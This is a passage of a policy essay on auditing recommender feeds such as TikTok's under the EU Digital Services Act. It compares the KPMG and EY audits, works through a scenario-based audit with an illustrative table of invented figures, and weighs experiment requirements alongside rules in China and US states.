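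A regulator could use figures like these to judge whether a safeguard is effective. The figures come mostly from the plaintiffs' side, some are several years old, and TikTok has not had a full opportunity to present its evidence. The documents so far also contain little about the recommender itself. But TikTok clearly had ways to test a safeguard that do not appear in its public assessments.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) finds that Snap and YouTube also concentrate on risks from content and users in their EU assessments, although court documents show that their staff were looking at risks from product design. The civil society group ECNL (2026) reviewed three years of assessments, each more than 100 pages long, and found that they had become better organised but their content had not meaningfully improved.

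### What the auditor could check

The accounting firm KPMG audited TikTok for the first round of DSA reports, covering August 2023 to June 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares KPMG's report with those by another firm, EY, on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

One of KPMG's tasks was to check whether TikTok's feed changes when users change their recommendation settings. KPMG said it could not determine this for the whole ten-month period because it lacked sufficient evidence about all the changes to the recommender. Solarova and colleagues attribute the problem to continuous retraining. If TikTok had retrained its model once a day, the period would have covered about 300 versions, and a test on one afternoon would have examined only one.

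EY reached more positive conclusions but published less evidence for them. It inspected YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings influenced them, but did not report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, it established that users could find and use the settings. The two reports are nearly identical, although the platforms differ.

Audits under the DSA follow a standard that grew out of financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents and code samples, interview staff, watch procedures and repeat some of them. These methods work well for a payment-approval system, which should behave the same way unless someone changes it, but badly for a recommender, which changes as it learns from its users.

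Outsiders also can't check much of what KPMG and EY did. Detailed procedures may be in confidential annexes, and the public reports on the recommender settings don't include the data needed to repeat the tests. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) found that the Commission had committed maladministration by refusing to give the public access to a large social media company's risk assessment.

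### Auditing a scenario

Anna-Katharina Meßmer and Martin Degeling, then at the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, proposed in 2023 that auditors should start from a specific way a platform could hurt someone. Solarova and colleagues summarise the method's four steps as planning, defining scenarios, developing measurements and evaluating the results. The rabbit-hole case shows how the method could work.

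At the planning stage, the auditor chooses the For You feed for users aged 13 to 17 and maps the parts that could cause repetition, such as retrieval, ranking and dispersion. Teenagers, psychiatrists and TikTok's engineers help identify what could go wrong.

They then write a scenario in which a 15-year-old whose friend has died lingers on videos about grief. Within days, such videos fill the feed. Tapping "not interested" helps only briefly, and the teenager sleeps badly and feels worse. This scenario has steps that an auditor can test separately, unlike "risks to mental wellbeing".

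The auditor runs groups of simulated teenage accounts and counts the sad videos they receive. It also sets a limit before seeing any results, say 10 sad videos in every 100. The results below are invented.

| Simulated accounts | Sad videos per 100 shown |
|---|---|
| Never linger on sad videos | 4 |
| Linger on them, dispersion on | 22 |
| Linger on them, dispersion off | 30 |
| Linger on them, dispersion on, first 100 videos after tapping "not interested" | 12 |
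| The same accounts 500 videos later | 20 |

In the evaluation, the auditor finds that lingering adds 26 sad videos per 100 without dispersion and 18 with it, so dispersion prevents less than a third of the increase. The "not interested" button helps more at first, but most of its effect then disappears. The feed stays above the limit throughout, so TikTok would have to strengthen its safeguards and repeat the test.

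Independent researchers could produce every row except the one with dispersion off, which requires TikTok's cooperation. To look for a wider feedback loop, the auditor could run identical accounts every month. If the count rose from 22 to 27 while the accounts' behaviour stayed the same, something about the platform would have changed. The auditor could then use release logs and the supply of new videos to help determine whether retraining was responsible.

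The simulated accounts would not test the last part of the scenario, the effect on the teenager's sleep and mood. To test that, the auditor would need people's own reports linked to records of what they had seen, preferably from a randomised trial. An auditor working from scenarios also finds only the harms somebody thought to write down, and few people would have written one in which a toxicity filter makes its users lonelier.

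Solarova and colleagues like the approach but object that it still relies heavily on code reviews, documents and interface tests. They want auditors to simulate users and watch how the algorithm responds, as in the example. The two ideas work well together because auditors can use a scenario to decide which behaviour to simulate.

### Are the audits a whitewash?

Critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that make a company look accountable without really testing it. Audits under the DSA raise this concern because platforms choose and pay their auditors, who may want to be hired again the next year. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that some of the compliance benchmarks also came from the platforms.

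The published opinions give some support to both sides. Compact (2026) reports on the second year of audits, using figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| Opinions on individual obligations | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second year, auditors gave 19 platforms a negative overall opinion and only one, Stripchat, a fully positive opinion. A single failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative. KPMG sells such audits, so it has an interest in how people see them, but firms that wanted only to please their clients would be unlikely to give nearly all of them negative opinions. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors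 for the second year running.

The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X was the only company to receive any negative audit opinions in the first year on Articles 34 and 35, which cover systemic risk. Auditors declined to give an opinion in four cases where the Commission was already investigating. They may have had good legal reasons, but this left the public without an independent view of some of the most disputed assessments.

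The best argument for paid auditors is that they can question engineers, inspect configurations and see internal tests that a researcher might spend a year requesting. KPMG could say that its evidence on TikTok's recommender was insufficient partly because it had internal access and had asked for more evidence. A publicly funded auditor would have fewer conflicts of interest but would need the same access and similar expertise.

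Weak methods seem to be a bigger obstacle to auditing feedback loops than platforms paying their own auditors. Even an honest auditor will miss the loop if they test a changing system only once. But payment could make this problem worse. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its tests, while YouTube received positive ones for claims without published statistics. If that pattern holds more widely, auditors can please the platforms that pay them by testing less thoroughly.

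Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every positive opinion on a recommender to include the sample size, error rates, test dates and model versions. They could also require platforms to change auditors every few years. Neither measure would help much if platforms ignored the results. In a preliminary finding of 3 December 2026, the European Commission alleged that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

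### Filing in China, feed limits in US states

Under rules in force since March 2022, China requires any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file information about its recommendation algorithm with the government, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction. The public registry contains only short descriptions, so independent researchers learn much less from the filings than the state does. The rules also require platforms to promote officially approved values, which makes them a tool of political control as well as consumer protection.

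New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. These laws limit the use of a child's data to choose posts, instead of requiring platforms to assess the resulting risks. A regulator can check compliance with this limit more easily than it can check whether a safeguard is "effective". However, the platform has to know who is a minor, and a teenager who already follows accounts about self-harm could still see their posts in a chronological feed. Technology companies have challenged such laws under the First Amendment, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's law in place.

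The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. The word "solely" could weaken the ban, since a platform might comply by adding a minor second signal to a formula that engagement still dominates.

### Should regulators require experiments?

The DSA already requires platforms to assess risks before they launch a feature likely to affect those risks, but it does not explicitly require an experiment. Regulators could require one before any major change to a ranking system.

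The case for including experiments in risk assessments is that an assessment without one is mostly a forecast, and forecasts about feeds are often wrong. Companies already run A/B tests before most launches, so the main extra work would be measuring harm as well as engagement. The results would also give the Commission better evidence to examine than a rating of "Medium".

Opponents can point to TikTok's decision to withhold a safety feature, which the senators called "depraved", according to Fortune (2026). A badly written rule could force companies to withhold such features more often. An experiment can also delay a useful fix. Suppose a new safeguard would keep 10,000 teenagers a day out of rabbit holes. A six-week test that gives it to only half of them leaves 5,000 unprotected each day, or 210,000 exposures over the test. But if the safeguard unexpectedly makes things worse, the same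 test halves the damage and reveals the mistake.

A more serious objection is that testing could give false reassurance, because an ordinary A/B test can miss most of a feedback loop's effect. A platform that passed one could cite it in its defence, and a regulator that had approved the test's design would find it awkward to object.

On balance, regulators should require platforms to run experiments on major changes, but only under rules that address these problems. The experiments should be designed to detect feedback loops and should continue after launch. Platforms should be able to make emergency safety fixes at once and evaluate them later. They should never remove a safeguard from children as an experiment. They can test a new, unproven safeguard on consenting adults first, then release it to regions in a random order.

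The definition of a major change should count the combined effect of a year's changes. If the threshold were a 1-percentage-point rise in the share of sad videos from any single change, a company could make ten changes of 0.9 points each, for a total of 9 points, without triggering a test. The combined effect should be measured against a group of adult volunteers who keep the old system, with a model trained only on the group's behaviour.
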